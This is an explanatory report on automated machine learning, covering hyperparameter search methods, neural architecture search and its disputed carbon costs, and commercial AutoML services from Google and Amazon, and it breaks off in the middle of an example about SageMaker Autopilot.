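# Industrial automation of AI development: automated machine-learning products and who can build AI

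## Which steps of building a machine-learning model can be automated?

In machine learning, a computer works out a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. Someone who wants to forecast sales, for example, collects past cases, picks a general form for the rule, and has the computer adjust the numbers in that form until its answers fit the cases. The finished rule is called a model. Building a good model requires many choices, and specialists used to make nearly all of them by hand, with a lot of trial and error.

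Automated machine learning (AutoML) is software that makes some of the choices involved in building a model by trying candidates and scoring them. Amazon launched a cloud service with some AutoML functions in late 2017, and Google followed in early 2018 (De Bie, De Raedt and colleagues, *Automating Data Science*, 2022). Companies have since begun to give parts of the work to AI agents that write code and run experiments. People disagree about where this will lead. It might let far more firms build AI, or it might make them dependent on the few that sell the tools. Some see it as an early form of AI that improves itself. Much depends on which choices the software makes, and these are easiest to see by following one model from start to finish.

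### One model, from question to monitoring

Suppose a shop wants to use loyalty-card records to predict which customers are about to leave, so that it can send them a voucher. Someone first has to define leaving, because shoppers don't have a contract to cancel, as a phone company's customers do. In *ChurnNet*, Saif, Maggiore and colleagues (2026) worked out a definition with a marketing firm. They compared each customer's last 20 weeks with the 40 weeks before, and counted the customer as gone if both spending and the number of purchases had dropped far enough. With the threshold at a 70% drop, one of their datasets had 12,425 leavers among 155,879 customers. Their loosest definition, which set the spending threshold at a 50% drop, gave 21,858 leavers among the same customers. The right definition can't be determined from the purchase records alone, because it depends on what a voucher costs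 and whether someone who has halved their shopping is worth one.

The next step is preparing the data. Somebody joins the tables, removes refunds and errors, labels every customer "left" or "stayed", and decides whom to leave out. Saif and colleagues dropped everyone who had bought something in fewer than 20 separate weeks, which cut that dataset from 490,138 customers to 155,879. There are decent reasons for this, but it means the model was trained without data on occasional shoppers.

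The model's input is a row of numbers, called features, for each customer. In *A Rolling-Window Framework for Churn Prediction and Behavioral Driver Identification*, Mufti, Hammad and colleagues (2026) built a similar system for a car-wash booking service. They condensed 30 days of each customer's behaviour into 40 features, such as the number of bookings, the days since the last one, and whether bookings were declining. The model used these to predict whether the customer would book anything in the following 30 days.

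The next choice is the type of model. A popular one for tables like this is XGBoost, a program that builds a few hundred small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Another is a neural network, which passes the numbers through layers of simple units joined by adjustable weights. The layers, their sizes and how they connect make up its architecture. A third option is to fine-tune a foundation model, a large model that its developer trained on broad data and that others adapt. Fine-tuning means continuing the training on the shop's own records. The larger model is not always more accurate. Saif and colleagues fine-tuned a pre-trained time-series model, and on a test with equal numbers of leavers and stayers it got 72% right, against 77% for XGBoost. They did little to tune the pre-trained model, so the gap may overstate the difference.

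Every type of model has hyperparameters, which are settings that someone chooses before training and that training does not adjust. For the tree model, these include the number of trees, the maximum depth of each, the size of the correction each makes (the learning rate), and the shares of customers and features used to train each tree. Mufti and colleagues settled on 400 trees, a maximum depth of eight, a learning rate of 0.05, and 80% for both shares.

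Computers have always done the training. The program adjusts the model's weights, or the branching points of its trees, to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the answers are on the training data. A model can overfit, which means it fits accidents of the training cases and does badly on new ones. Builders therefore hold back some cases as validation data, which they use to compare settings, and usually a separate test set that they use only at the end. Customer data should be split by date, because random shuffling can let the model train on information from after the period it is tested on. The choice of score also matters. If 8% of customers leave, a model that predicts nobody will leave is right 92% of the time but is useless because it identifies none of those who do. All of this takes computing power, or compute, which builders often count in GPU-hours (one graphics processor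 running for one hour).

Finally, the shop deploys the model by connecting it to the system that sends out vouchers, and monitors it. The car-wash model's accuracy fell from 87.6% on its original test data to 83.1% on bookings from June and July 2025, about half a year later, with no retraining. Somebody has to notice the drop and decide what to do about it.

### A search wrapped around a search

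Choosing the hyperparameters means solving one optimisation problem around another. Franceschi, Frasconi and colleagues (2018), in *Bilevel Programming for Hyperparameter Optimization and Meta-Learning*, set this out formally. Write λ for a configuration (one complete set of hyperparameters) and w for the model's weights. Then:

- Inner problem: w*(λ) = the w that minimises the training loss under configuration λ
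- Outer problem: choose the λ that minimises the validation loss of w*(λ)

The inner problem is ordinary training. Specialists used to solve the outer problem by hand, and AutoML automates it. In the simplest approach, each new value of λ requires a full training run.

A small example shows why the two levels need different data. Suppose the shop predicts next month's spending as w times this month's. The only training customer spent 1 and then 3 (in hundreds of euros), and the only validation customer spent 1 and then 2. The hyperparameter λ sets the penalty on large weights, so training minimises (3 − w)² + λw², which gives w = 3/(1 + λ).

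| λ | Fitted w | Training error, (3 − w)² | Validation error, (2 − w)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

A penalty of zero always gives the lowest training error, because any penalty moves the weight away from the closest fit. Only the error on the validation customer gives a reason to prefer 0.5. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the general point that without separate data, the outer level would pick settings that overfit.

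The same search can also choose the type of model. *Automated Machine Learning* (Elshawi, Maher and Sakr, 2019) treats the algorithm and its hyperparameters as one joint choice, made within a time budget. On one public dataset, accuracy varied by around 5% with the hyperparameters of a single tree-based algorithm and by around 20% with the choice of algorithm.

Each added setting multiplies the number of configurations to try. Six settings with five possible values each give 5⁶ = 15,625 configurations. At one minute per training run, trying them all takes about 11 days on one machine, and a seventh setting raises that to about 54 days. If each run takes an hour on a graphics processor, the original six settings take about 21 months on a single processor. Real networks have more settings and can take much longer to train, so search algorithms use the results of early trials to choose later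 ones.

A wide enough search can also give a worthless model a respectable validation score by chance. If 15,625 worthless models each tossed a coin for each of 100 validation customers, the average model would get 50 right, but the luckiest would get about 70. The main protection is to test the chosen model on a fresh set of data.

### What suits automation and what resists it

De Bie and colleagues classify tasks by how precisely they can be specified and how much they depend on knowledge of the field. They rate model building as precise and fairly independent of the field, which they think is the main reason AutoML succeeded there first. In a competition in 2015 and 2016, the open-source tool Auto-sklearn significantly outperformed human experts, although experts could still improve the winning systems' models by hand.

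The outer loop of the nested problem can run unattended when a computer can score each candidate and trials are quick enough to repeat many times. Tuning the shop's trees meets both conditions, but defining "leaving" fails the first, because a new definition changes the score itself. XGBoost's accuracy in the balanced test rose from 77% to 80% when Saif and colleagues moved from their strictest definition to their loosest, probably because the looser one supplied more training cases and made the two groups easier to tell apart. An automated search that could change the definition would therefore select the loosest one, for reasons unrelated to vouchers.

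*AutoML to Date and Beyond* (Karmaker, Hassan and colleagues, 2020) grades tools from level 0, where people program everything themselves, to level 6, where software also formulates the prediction task and recommends what to do with the results. Its table of existing systems has only question marks for level 6. The paper cites practitioners at Facebook for the view that setting up the right prediction task often matters more than the choice of algorithm.

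Judging the data is hard to automate for a related reason. Saif and colleagues trained their model on the last 20 weeks before customers stopped buying for those who left, and on a random 20 weeks for those who stayed. But a shop using the model does not know which customers are about to stop buying, so the model may do worse in use than in testing. Tuning would not reveal this problem, because validation data built the same way has the same flaw, but a person who thinks about how the shop will use the model can spot it.

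De Bie and colleagues cite an estimate that preparing data often accounts for 80% of the human effort in a project. The figure is rough, but if it is close to right, automating everything else perfectly would save only about a fifth of the work. Software can do parts of this preparation, such as filling in missing values or flagging outliers. Monitoring can also be partly automated. Software can recompute the error every week, raise an alarm and rerun the training, but someone who knows the shop has to judge whether the old set-up still makes sense after customers have changed. Even validation accuracy is only a proxy metric, a quick offline score used in place of what the company cares about, which here is customers kept per euro of vouchers.

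Most of this analysis predates capable language-model agents. Classic AutoML needs a finished data table and a scoring metric before it can start. An agent takes instructions in ordinary language, so it can at least attempt the loosely defined steps. *How Much Automation Does a Data Scientist Want?* (2021) had already listed ten stages, from gathering requirements to making decisions, with something a system might do at each. Researchers have mostly worked on the middle stages. *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2025) catalogues 45 data-science agents, of which 17 cover model building, six cover understanding the business problem and acquiring data, and one covers deployment and monitoring. *Large Language Models in the Data Science Lifecycle* (Chintakunta, Nascimento and Guimaraes, 2025) found the same imbalance in the literature, with 33 papers on model building,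 three on defining the problem and one on deployment. These counts measure research attention and are weak evidence of which steps can be automated.

*A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (Horstmann, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on seven stages of a study of fly behaviour. Nearly every attempt succeeded at computing features from given equations and at classifying behaviour from labelled examples. Every attempt failed at tracking the flies' bodies on video, where the agents had no correct answers or score and had to judge their own output. Almost every agent also failed to divide the flies' steps into phases, even though that task came with some labelled examples, so the lack of a score doesn't fully explain the failures. No agent completed the full pipeline.

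In *AgentDS Technical Report*, Luo, Du and colleagues (2026) describe a competition they ran on 17 business problems, such as predicting which customers will redeem a coupon. The 29 teams could use any AI tools, and the best AI system working alone would have placed ninth. The comparison put the AI systems at a disadvantage, because teams had ten days while the systems had ten minutes per problem, and the organisers had designed the data so that generic methods would do poorly. People contributed by noticing when the test data differed from the training data and by adding knowledge that the tables lacked, such as the normal range of a vital sign. They also sometimes rejected the model with the best validation score because they suspected overfitting.

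Stronger models have come out since these two studies, so the exact failures may be out of date. *DSAgentBench* (August 2026) still reports low success rates for the strongest agents it covers on complete data-science jobs in a real desktop environment. This probably means that agents can now propose an answer at every step, but someone who knows what the shop wants still has to check the answers to the vague ones.

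### Three things called automation of AI development

The phrase covers activities that differ in who runs them and whose models they improve.

Search algorithms solve the outer problem. Many are free software, and anyone with a table of data, a score to optimize and some compute can run them. They choose only from a search space, the set of candidates a person has allowed.

Commercial products offer such methods as a service, usually with data handling and hosting included. *Human-AI Collaboration in Data Science* (2019) reports that open-source tools such as Auto-sklearn automated the choice and tuning of models, while the companies H2O and DataRobot were building products that also handled deployment and monitoring. The buyer is typically a firm like the shop, which supplies its own data and gets a model back.

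An ML engineering agent is a language model with tools. It proposes a change to a model, writes the code, trains the changed model and evaluates it. Companies run these agents on their own models and need not sell the agents. A customer-prediction service that any shop can rent is evidence about who can build AI, but it is little evidence about whether AI can speed up its own development. The agents inside large companies matter much more for that question.

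## How do hyperparameter tuning and architecture search work?

Tuning algorithms differ in how they choose the next configuration and how much they train a model with it before evaluating the result. Most of the key papers appeared between 2012 and 2019. The tuning methods are still in everyday use, but architecture search, which got most of the publicity, now has a narrower role.

### Grid search and random search

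Grid search trains a model with every combination of a few listed values for each setting. *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms* (Snoek, Larochelle and Adams, 2012) mentions a text-analysis project that tuned three settings on a grid of 6 × 6 × 8 values, which meant 288 training runs.

Random search draws each setting at random from a range, and it usually works better than grid search. Suppose the error of the shop's tree model depends heavily on the learning rate and hardly at all on the share of features each tree uses. A five-by-five grid of these two settings covers only five learning rates in 25 runs, while random search covers 25.

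The number of random runs needed to find a fairly good configuration doesn't depend on the number of hyperparameters. Each run has a 5% chance of landing among the best 5% of configurations, so the chance that at least one of 60 runs does is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. When good configurations are rare, however, the best 5% still includes many mediocre ones.

Neither method makes any use of earlier results. The sixtieth random draw is as blind as the first.

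### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation uses the results so far to choose the next trial. It relies on a surrogate model, a cheap statistical model that predicts the validation error of configurations nobody has tried. Snoek and colleagues used a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar configurations have similar errors. For any configuration it gives a predicted error μ and a standard deviation σ, which is small near past trials and large far away from them. The procedure is a loop:

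1. Train the model with a few configurations and record the validation errors.
2. Fit the surrogate to all the results so far.
3. Find the configuration with the highest expected improvement, according to the surrogate.
4. Train the model with that configuration, add the result to the list and return to step 2.

Expected improvement is the average amount by which a trial would beat the lowest error so far, counting a trial that fails to beat it as zero. For a Gaussian process it has an exact formula:

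EI = σ × [γ Φ(γ) + φ(γ)], where γ = (lowest error so far − μ) / σ

Here φ is the standard bell curve and Φ(γ) is the area under it to the left of γ, which equals the probability that the trial sets a new record. Take a case where the lowest error so far is 10% and there are two candidates for the next run:

| Candidate | Predicted error μ | Uncertainty σ | Chance of a new record | Expected improvement |
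|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.5% | 0.2 points | 99% | 0.50 points |
| B | 10.5% | 2 points | 40% | 0.57 points |

Candidate A is close to something that already worked and would almost certainly bring a small gain. Candidate B will probably be worse than the record but could be much better. The formula scores B slightly higher. A rule that maximised the chance of a new record would pick A and could keep taking tiny steps around the same spot. Snoek and colleagues preferred expected improvement partly for this reason.

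Because some configurations take far longer to train than others, they also offered a version that maximises expected improvement per second. They averaged over many plausible values of the Gaussian process's own settings, such as how quickly similarity fades with distance, rather than fixing one value for each. On a standard test function, their method found the minimum in fewer than half as many trials as a leading rival, and on several real models it matched or beat settings that experts had chosen.

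*Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) cites evidence that with many hyperparameters, standard Bayesian optimisation does about as well as random search. Fitting an ordinary Gaussian process also takes time proportional to the cube of the number of trials, so doubling the trials makes each fit take about eight times as long. And basic Bayesian optimisation trains every configuration it chooses to the end, even when its early results are poor.

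### Successive halving

Successive halving saves compute by training many configurations briefly, dropping the worst, and training the rest for longer. The original version dropped half each round. The usual choice now is to keep the best third and triple their training budget.

Take 27 configurations of a network that needs 27 GPU-hours for full training:

| Round | Configurations | GPU-hours for each | GPU-hours for the round |
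|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 1 | 27 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 | 27 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 4 | 1 | 27 | 27 |

The total is 108 GPU-hours. Training all 27 configurations fully would take 27 × 27 = 729 GPU-hours, nearly seven times as much. If the program keeps each remaining configuration's weights and resumes training instead of starting over, the later rounds need only 2, 6 and 18 hours per configuration. The total then falls to 81 GPU-hours, a ninth of the time needed to train every configuration fully.

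The method works only if early results predict final ones. A network with a low learning rate may start slowly but finish best, and a search that judged it after one hour of training would discard it. *An Asymptotically Optimal Multi-Armed Bandit Algorithm and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2020) describes how, with a fixed budget, trying more configurations leaves less training for each and raises the risk of stopping a good one too soon, while trying fewer wastes long runs on poor ones.

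Nobody knows the right balance in advance, so Hyperband tries several. For the network above, it would run successive halving four times. The first run would start 27 configurations at one hour each, the second 12 at three hours, and the third six at nine hours, while the fourth would train four configurations fully from the start. Each run uses roughly the same number of GPU-hours, and together they take 423 GPU-hours for 49 configurations. In their own tests on a range of models, Li and colleagues found Hyperband 5 to 30 times faster than popular Bayesian optimisation methods.

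Hyperband draws its configurations at random. *BOHB* (2018) combines it with Bayesian optimisation, using a surrogate to choose configurations and halving to discard the weaker ones. Google's tuning service Vizier also pairs a surrogate with early stopping. These methods have spread well beyond computer science. For example, *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), a text for economists, teaches both Bayesian optimisation and Hyperband.

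### Searching for an architecture

Neural architecture search applies the same idea to the layout of a network. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) treat it as a special case of hyperparameter tuning with three parts: a search space of possible layouts, a search strategy that picks which ones to try, and a way to estimate the performance of each, either by training it fully or by a method that needs less computation.

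*Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016), a paper from Google, made the field famous. Zoph and Le tested their method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes. They searched over convolutional networks, whose layers slide small grids of weights (filters) over an image to pick up local patterns. For each layer, the program chose from four filter heights, four filter widths and four numbers of filters. That gives 64 options per layer, so a 15-layer network has 64¹⁵, or about 10²⁷, possible layouts, not counting the choice of which layers to connect.

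The search strategy was a second neural network, the controller. It was a recurrent network, which produces a sequence one item at a time and feeds each item back in before producing the next. One cycle went like this:

1. The controller gives a probability to each possible filter height for the first layer, and the program draws one. With that choice as input, the controller does the same for the filter width, and so on until the description of the network is complete.
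2. The program builds the network and trains it from scratch on 45,000 images, going through them 50 times.
3. The program measures the network's accuracy on 5,000 images held back from training. It takes the best accuracy from the last five passes and cubes it. The result is the reward.
4. The program adjusts the controller's weights so that choices which led to an above-average reward become more likely and the others less likely.

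The last step needs a trick, because a choice between a filter three pixels high and one five pixels high has no slope that ordinary training could follow. Zoph and Le used a standard rule from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. With R for the reward, b for a running average of earlier results and θ for the controller's weights, the rule is:

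change in θ ∝ (R − b) × gradient of log P(the choices made)

If b is 0.75, a network with 92% accuracy gets a reward of 0.92³ ≈ 0.78, so R − b is positive and the controller becomes more likely to repeat those choices. A network with 90% accuracy gets a reward of about 0.73, which makes the controller less likely to repeat the choices behind it. Cubing the accuracy widens the gap between the two networks from 0.02 to about 0.05.

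Zoph and Le trained 12,800 networks in all, 800 at a time on 800 graphics processors. The best design had 39 layers and misclassified 4.47% of the test images. After they added 40 filters to every layer by hand, the error fell to 3.65%. A comparable network designed by people had an error of 3.74%, and another human design, which used a space-saving technique that was not part of the search, had an error of 3.46%.

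People had done much of the work. They fixed the positions of two layers that shrink the image, started the search with shallow networks and deepened them on a schedule, and tuned the winner's learning rate with an ordinary grid search. The program had therefore roughly matched the experts on a small benchmark while searching within a space they had defined. The controller also designed a component for a language model, and the resulting model beat the previous best result on a small standard text collection by a clear margin.

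A later paper that Zoph and Le co-wrote reports that the search took 28 days, or 22,400 GPU-days, which is about 61 years on a single GPU. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of the field, gives two weeks, which would halve the total. Either way, very few organisations could have repeated the search. Nonetheless, in Google's announcement, *Using Machine Learning to Explore Neural Network Architecture*, Le and Zoph (2017) called the approach "AutoML" and hoped it would let non-experts create networks for their own needs. Within a year Google was using the name for a cloud product.

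### From small images to large ones

A search that trains thousands of networks on CIFAR-10 takes a lot of computation. The same search was infeasible on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million much larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues addressed this problem in *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017) by searching for a small building block instead of a whole network.

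They called the block a cell. People decided how to stack the cells, and the controller designed only two kinds: one that keeps the image the same size and one that halves its height and width. Each cell had five parts, and each part took five choices: two inputs, an operation for each input from a list of 13, and a way to combine the results. The controller therefore made 50 choices across the two cells. Because a cell doesn't depend on the size of the image or the depth of the network, a cell found on small images also fits a network for large ones.

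The search ran for four days on 500 graphics processors, about 2,000 GPU-days. It trained 20,000 candidates briefly and then the best 250 in full. The team stacked more copies of the winning cells to make a larger network, NASNet, and trained its weights from scratch on ImageNet. NASNet put the right label first on 82.7% of test images, 1.2 points better than the best published human design. An unpublished human design had also reached 82.7%, but it needed nearly twice the computation per image. A small version of NASNet for phones scored 74.0%, about three points above human designs that needed a similar amount of computation.

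This is better evidence for architecture search than the 2016 result, because the cells did well on a harder task than the one the program had optimised. But much of the success came from the search space. Zoph and colleagues also tried random search in the same space. It did only slightly worse than the controller, by a smaller gap than in the 2016 paper, so they concluded that the space was well built. However, *Automated Deep Learning* (2021) reports criticism that cells of this type have so many parallel branches that the finished networks run slowly.

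### Sharing weights between candidates

Both Google searches trained every candidate from scratch and then threw its weights away. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (2018) introduced a method, known as ENAS, that shares weights between candidates. ENAS builds one large network containing every option in the search space, and each candidate is a path through it. Candidates that use the same operation in the same place share its weights, so training one partly trains many others, and scoring a new one takes a quick test with the existing weights. A single search took about half a GPU-day.

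*DARTS* (2018) went further and got rid of the controller. At each place in the network, DARTS runs all the possible operations at once and adds up their outputs in adjustable proportions:

output = Σ pₒ × o(x), where pₒ = exp(αₒ) / Σ exp(α)

Here x is the input, o is an operation and αₒ is a number that sets its share. Since the shares can change smoothly, ordinary gradient descent can adjust them. As in hyperparameter tuning, the problem has two levels, with the weights minimising the training loss and the α values minimising the validation loss. When the search ends, the program keeps the operation with the largest share in each place and deletes the rest.

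Weight sharing reduced computation but made the scores less reliable. *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) points out that weight sharing is not guaranteed to settle on a good answer, and that it keeps any single architecture from performing at its best. Shared weights are a compromise among thousands of networks, so the network that performs best with them might not be the best if each network had its own weights.

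### Random search as a rival

By 2018 there were many search strategies but few fair comparisons. The ENAS team had compared their method with one randomly chosen architecture, and the DARTS team had used eight random architectures for text and 24 for images. Li and Talwalkar tested random search with an adequate computing budget in the DARTS search space. They tried two versions, one with a form of successive halving and one with shared weights.

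| Method, on CIFAR-10 | Search cost (GPU-days) | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le's controller | 22,400 | 3.65% |
| NASNet, small version | 2,000 | 2.65% |
| ENAS | 0.5 | 2.89% |
| DARTS | 5 | 2.76% |
| Random search with halving | 9 | 3.03% |
| Random search with shared weights | 9.7 | 2.85% |

The computing times are only roughly comparable because the processors differed and the ENAS figure covers one run, whereas the DARTS team needed six GPU-days in all when it repeated the search. Still, random search came within 0.3 points of DARTS on images. On the text benchmark, random search with shared weights reached a perplexity of 55.5, against 55.7 for DARTS. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better.

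That win depended on the random seeds. When Li and Talwalkar repeated the text search with different ones, they got 56.5, and over six image searches the average error was 2.92%. Most other teams had reported only the best architecture from what was probably a single run. None of 12 papers on new search methods at major conferences supplied everything needed to reproduce its results exactly. Talwalkar had co-written the Hyperband paper, so he had an interest in early stopping looking good, but he and Li published their code and seeds, along with the disappointing repeat.

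Their experiments also show how unreliable quick scores are. They ran DARTS four times and trained the four resulting networks for longer. The network that led after 100 passes through the data was last after 600, so successive halving would have kept the wrong one.

Small training tricks could matter more than the search. NASNet's small version had an error of 3.41% without cutout, which blanks out a random patch of each training image, and 2.65% with it. That 0.76-point improvement is twice the spread among the last five rows of the table. On the text benchmark, a conventional human-designed network with well-tuned hyperparameters scored 56.3, matching the published ENAS result. A better human design scored 54.4, which beat every searched network in the comparison.

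The most likely explanation is that people had filled the search spaces with parts they already knew to work, so the spaces contained few bad networks and a clever search strategy could add little. The strategy could matter much more in a space built on fewer human assumptions, such as the one used by AutoML-Zero, a later Google project that searched for whole learning algorithms.

### The disputed energy bill

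Architecture search also became a symbol of AI's energy use, largely because Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, estimated that one search had caused 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of carbon dioxide emissions. That is about as much as five cars emit over their lifetimes, including fuel. The search, run by Google, produced the Evolved Transformer, a variant of the Transformer architecture behind today's language models.

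Strubell and colleagues had not run the search themselves, so they had to estimate its emissions. They multiplied its 979 million training steps by the time one step of the large Transformer takes on eight graphics processors, which gave 274,120 hours. They then applied average figures for power, cooling and the American electricity supply.

Two years later Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, put the figure at 3.2 tonnes, 88 times lower. Google's researchers had not searched with the large Transformer. They had used a smaller model, which made each step 2.3 times cheaper, and fed it an eighth as much data per step. Correcting for both brings the estimate down by a factor of about 19, to 15 tonnes. The remaining factor of about five comes from Google's own chips and its efficient data centre, which replaced the average ones in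 the estimate. The final sum is short enough to check:

6.8 days × 24 hours × 200 chips × 208 watts × 1.10 for overheads ≈ 7,470 kWh

At 0.431 kg of carbon dioxide per kWh, generating that electricity emits 3.2 tonnes, a little less than three passengers' share of the emissions from a return flight between San Francisco and New York.

The people correcting the record included everyone who wrote the original search paper, and outsiders can't check Google's power readings. But the larger part of the correction rests on details published in that paper. Strubell and colleagues listed the right running time on Google's chips, about 32,600 hours, but made an error when converting it to graphics processors. Strubell later made suggestions for the paper by Patterson and colleagues, who concede that the necessary details were scattered and easy to misread. The factor of 19 was therefore a mistake,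 while the factor of five depends on who runs the search. An organisation with ordinary hardware would have emitted nearer 15 tonnes than three.

Newspapers also wrongly reported the 284 tonnes as the emissions from training a single model. The figure was for a search, which happens once and produces a result that many models can use. Patterson and colleagues calculate that using the Evolved Transformer in one Google chatbot, Meena, saved 48.5 tonnes, about 15 times what the search had emitted. Such bad estimates were common. In *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) found outside estimates that were off by factors of 100 to 100,000.

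### Where architecture search is still used

As the Meena calculation suggests, architecture search has been most useful for making networks cheaper to train and run. If a network is used often enough, saving a quarter on each use covers the cost of the search. Google's EfficientNets, a family of image-recognition networks designed partly by such a search, were popular for this reason. By 2021, developers had made more than 4,000 copies of the code for them and a related family.

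The original method is impractical for large language models because one training run can take a month and the search needs thousands. Testing smaller models instead helps only if their ranking holds at full size. Developers can avoid the problem by starting from an already trained model. For its Llama-Nemotron models in 2025, the chip company NVIDIA took Meta's open-weight Llama 3 models and searched for replacements for parts of them that needed less computation, so that the models would run faster on its hardware. This kind of search trims an architecture that people designed, which is a more modest task than the one Zoph and Le gave their controller in 2016.

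## What do companies sell, and how do the products work?

Google and Amazon were early to turn search methods into managed services, software that a cloud company runs on its own machines and rents to customers. Their first services tuned the settings of models that customers had built. Later ones took a table or a folder of photographs and returned a finished model. Google has since closed several of these and directs their users to its foundation model, Gemini. Amazon sells both kinds of service.

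### Vizier, from internal tool to product

*Google Vizier* (2017), by Golovin, Solnik and colleagues, describes Vizier, a tuning service that Google built for its own engineers and that became the company's standard tuning tool. An engineer lists the settings to tune, the permitted values for each, and the score to maximise or minimise. Vizier then suggests one configuration after another, and the engineer's program trains a model with each and reports the score.

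Vizier receives only settings and scores, not the model or the data, so it can tune anything with adjustable settings and a measurable result. Google's teams also used it to choose font and thumbnail sizes on web pages, and once to improve a recipe for chocolate chip cookies. Chefs baked the recipes Vizier suggested, and staff in Google's cafés rated the cookies to provide the scores. Later rounds got very good ratings, but cookies with cayenne pepper were unexpectedly spicy because the dough for large batches had stood longer than the dough in the trial run.

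An engineer using Vizier doesn't have to pick a search algorithm. Vizier used Bayesian optimisation with expected improvement for searches of fewer than a thousand trials. Fitting a Gaussian process takes too long for searches of tens of thousands of trials, so Golovin and colleagues recommended Google's own local search method for those.

Vizier could also stop poor runs early. Its median rule stops a new run whose best score so far is below the median of the finished runs' average scores up to the same point. Suppose three finished runs averaged 70%, 74% and 78% accuracy over their first ten passes through the data. The median is 74%, so a new run whose best accuracy after ten passes is 72% would be stopped. In tests on an image network with 16 settings and a language model with 12, this rule made random search two to three times faster, and the search still found the best configuration.

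A team that retrains the same system every year can also reuse its old searches. Vizier fits a surrogate model to the oldest search, then fits another to the first one's errors on the next search, and so on up to the current search. Golovin and colleagues tested this with a chain of 30 searches, each covering ten settings and limited to six trials. By the end, the gap between the best configuration found and the true optimum was 37% of the gap that random search left. Six trials would normally be far too few for ten settings, so most of the benefit must have come from the earlier searches.

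Golovin and colleagues say Vizier has notably improved the models behind many Google products, but they give no figures. There is better evidence that Vizier is heavily used. One research project alone ran millions of trials, each of which trained a separate model.

Google sold parts of Vizier to outsiders as HyperTune, a feature of its cloud service for machine learning. It later offered a fuller version called AI Platform Vizier. In the documentation, Google still suggested using it to find the most delicious version of a recipe.

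### Amazon's tuning service

Amazon launched Automatic Model Tuning in December 2017 as part of SageMaker, its cloud service for training and hosting models. *Amazon SageMaker Automatic Model Tuning* (Perrone, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes much the same methods as Vizier's, including a Gaussian process, expected improvement and a median rule. But Amazon's service also trains the models. It runs each configuration as a separate job in the customer's account, on machines that Amazon sets up for that job, and each job gives the customer a usable model. Setting up the machines caused a noticeable delay for customers with small datasets until Amazon found ways to shorten it.

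Perrone and colleagues tuned two settings of XGBoost on a public marketing dataset and repeated the test with 50 random seeds. Bayesian optimisation beat random search at every number of trials. Amazon also offers random search, which customers who run many trials in parallel find useful because each trial can start without earlier results.

The service can also start from a customer's earlier searches. In one demonstration, an image classifier reached 33% accuracy in a first search, 47% in a second that built on it, and 52% in a third that added cropped, recoloured and rotated copies of the training images. The second search also ran more trials and the third used more varied data, so these figures don't isolate the effect of reusing earlier results.

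Some of the difficulty in running such a service comes from how customers use it. One customer searched a range that included zero, then reused the results in a search on a logarithmic scale. The second search failed because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Amazon's engineers have to anticipate such problems because customers can't repair the service themselves.

### Cloud AutoML and the promise of AI for every business

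Tuning services suit people who already have a model to tune. In January 2018, Google announced Cloud AutoML, a product for businesses that did not. Google argued in the launch announcement that only a handful of businesses had the talent and budget to make full use of machine learning, and that the product would open it to all businesses.

The first release, AutoML Vision, classified images. A customer uploaded labelled photographs through a drag-and-drop page, and Google trained a model on them. The customer could run the model on Google's cloud. Google promised a simple model in minutes and one ready for real use in as little as a day.

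In the announcement, Google credited two techniques without specifying how much each contributed: neural architecture search and transfer learning, in which training starts from a network already trained on other images. The search behind NASNet had taken about 2,000 GPU-days, so Google can't have run anything like it for each customer. Transfer learning probably contributed more, perhaps using architectures that Google had found in earlier searches.

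Google reported that AutoML Vision made fewer mistakes on public datasets than "generic ML APIs", meaning ready-made services that label images without training on the customer's own categories. That is a weak comparison, and the announcement gave no error rates. Customers were at an early stage with the product. Urban Outfitters was evaluating it for tagging clothes by pattern and neckline, Disney was building models to label merchandise by character, and the Zoological Society of London hoped to identify animals in millions of photographs from cameras in the wild.

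### How Autopilot turns a table into a model

Amazon's equivalent for tables of data is SageMaker Autopilot, which Das, Perrone and colleagues (2020), in *Amazon SageMaker Autopilot*, describe in unusual detail. Take the shop that wants to know which customers are about to leave. Someone there has to put the records into one table, with a row for each customer and a column marked "left" or "stayed". The shop then tells Autopilot where the table is, which column to predict and where to put the results. It can also set a budget. Autopilot does the rest:

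1. It checks the data, shuffles the rows and splits them into training and validation sets.
2. It calculates statistics for every column, such as the share of missing entries, and uses them to guess whether the column holds numbers, categories or text. From the target column it works out the type of problem: classification (which group a case belongs to) or regression (how large a number will be).
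3. A recommendation model that Amazon trained beforehand proposes up to ten pipelines. Each combines a way of preparing the columns with a learning algorithm, such as XGBoost.
4. It writes the pipelines out as code in a notebook, a document that mixes explanations with code the reader can run. A second notebook describes the data.
5. It tunes the pipelines, training up to 250 models, and ranks them.

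The shop can take the model at the top of the list, or stop after the fourth step, edit the code and continue from there.

Amazon does part of the search before any customer arrives. Preparing the columns involves so many settings that Bayesian optimisation did no better than random search, and searching them afresh for each customer would have cost too much. So Das and colleagues tried many randomly chosen strategies on a collection of datasets and recorded the error of each. They then picked the ten that did best as a group:

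choose the set I of ten strategies that minimises Σⱼ min (i in I) Pᵢⱼ

Here Pᵢⱼ is the error of strategy i on dataset j. For each dataset, only the best strategy in the set counts. An invented example with three strategies and room for two shows the effect:

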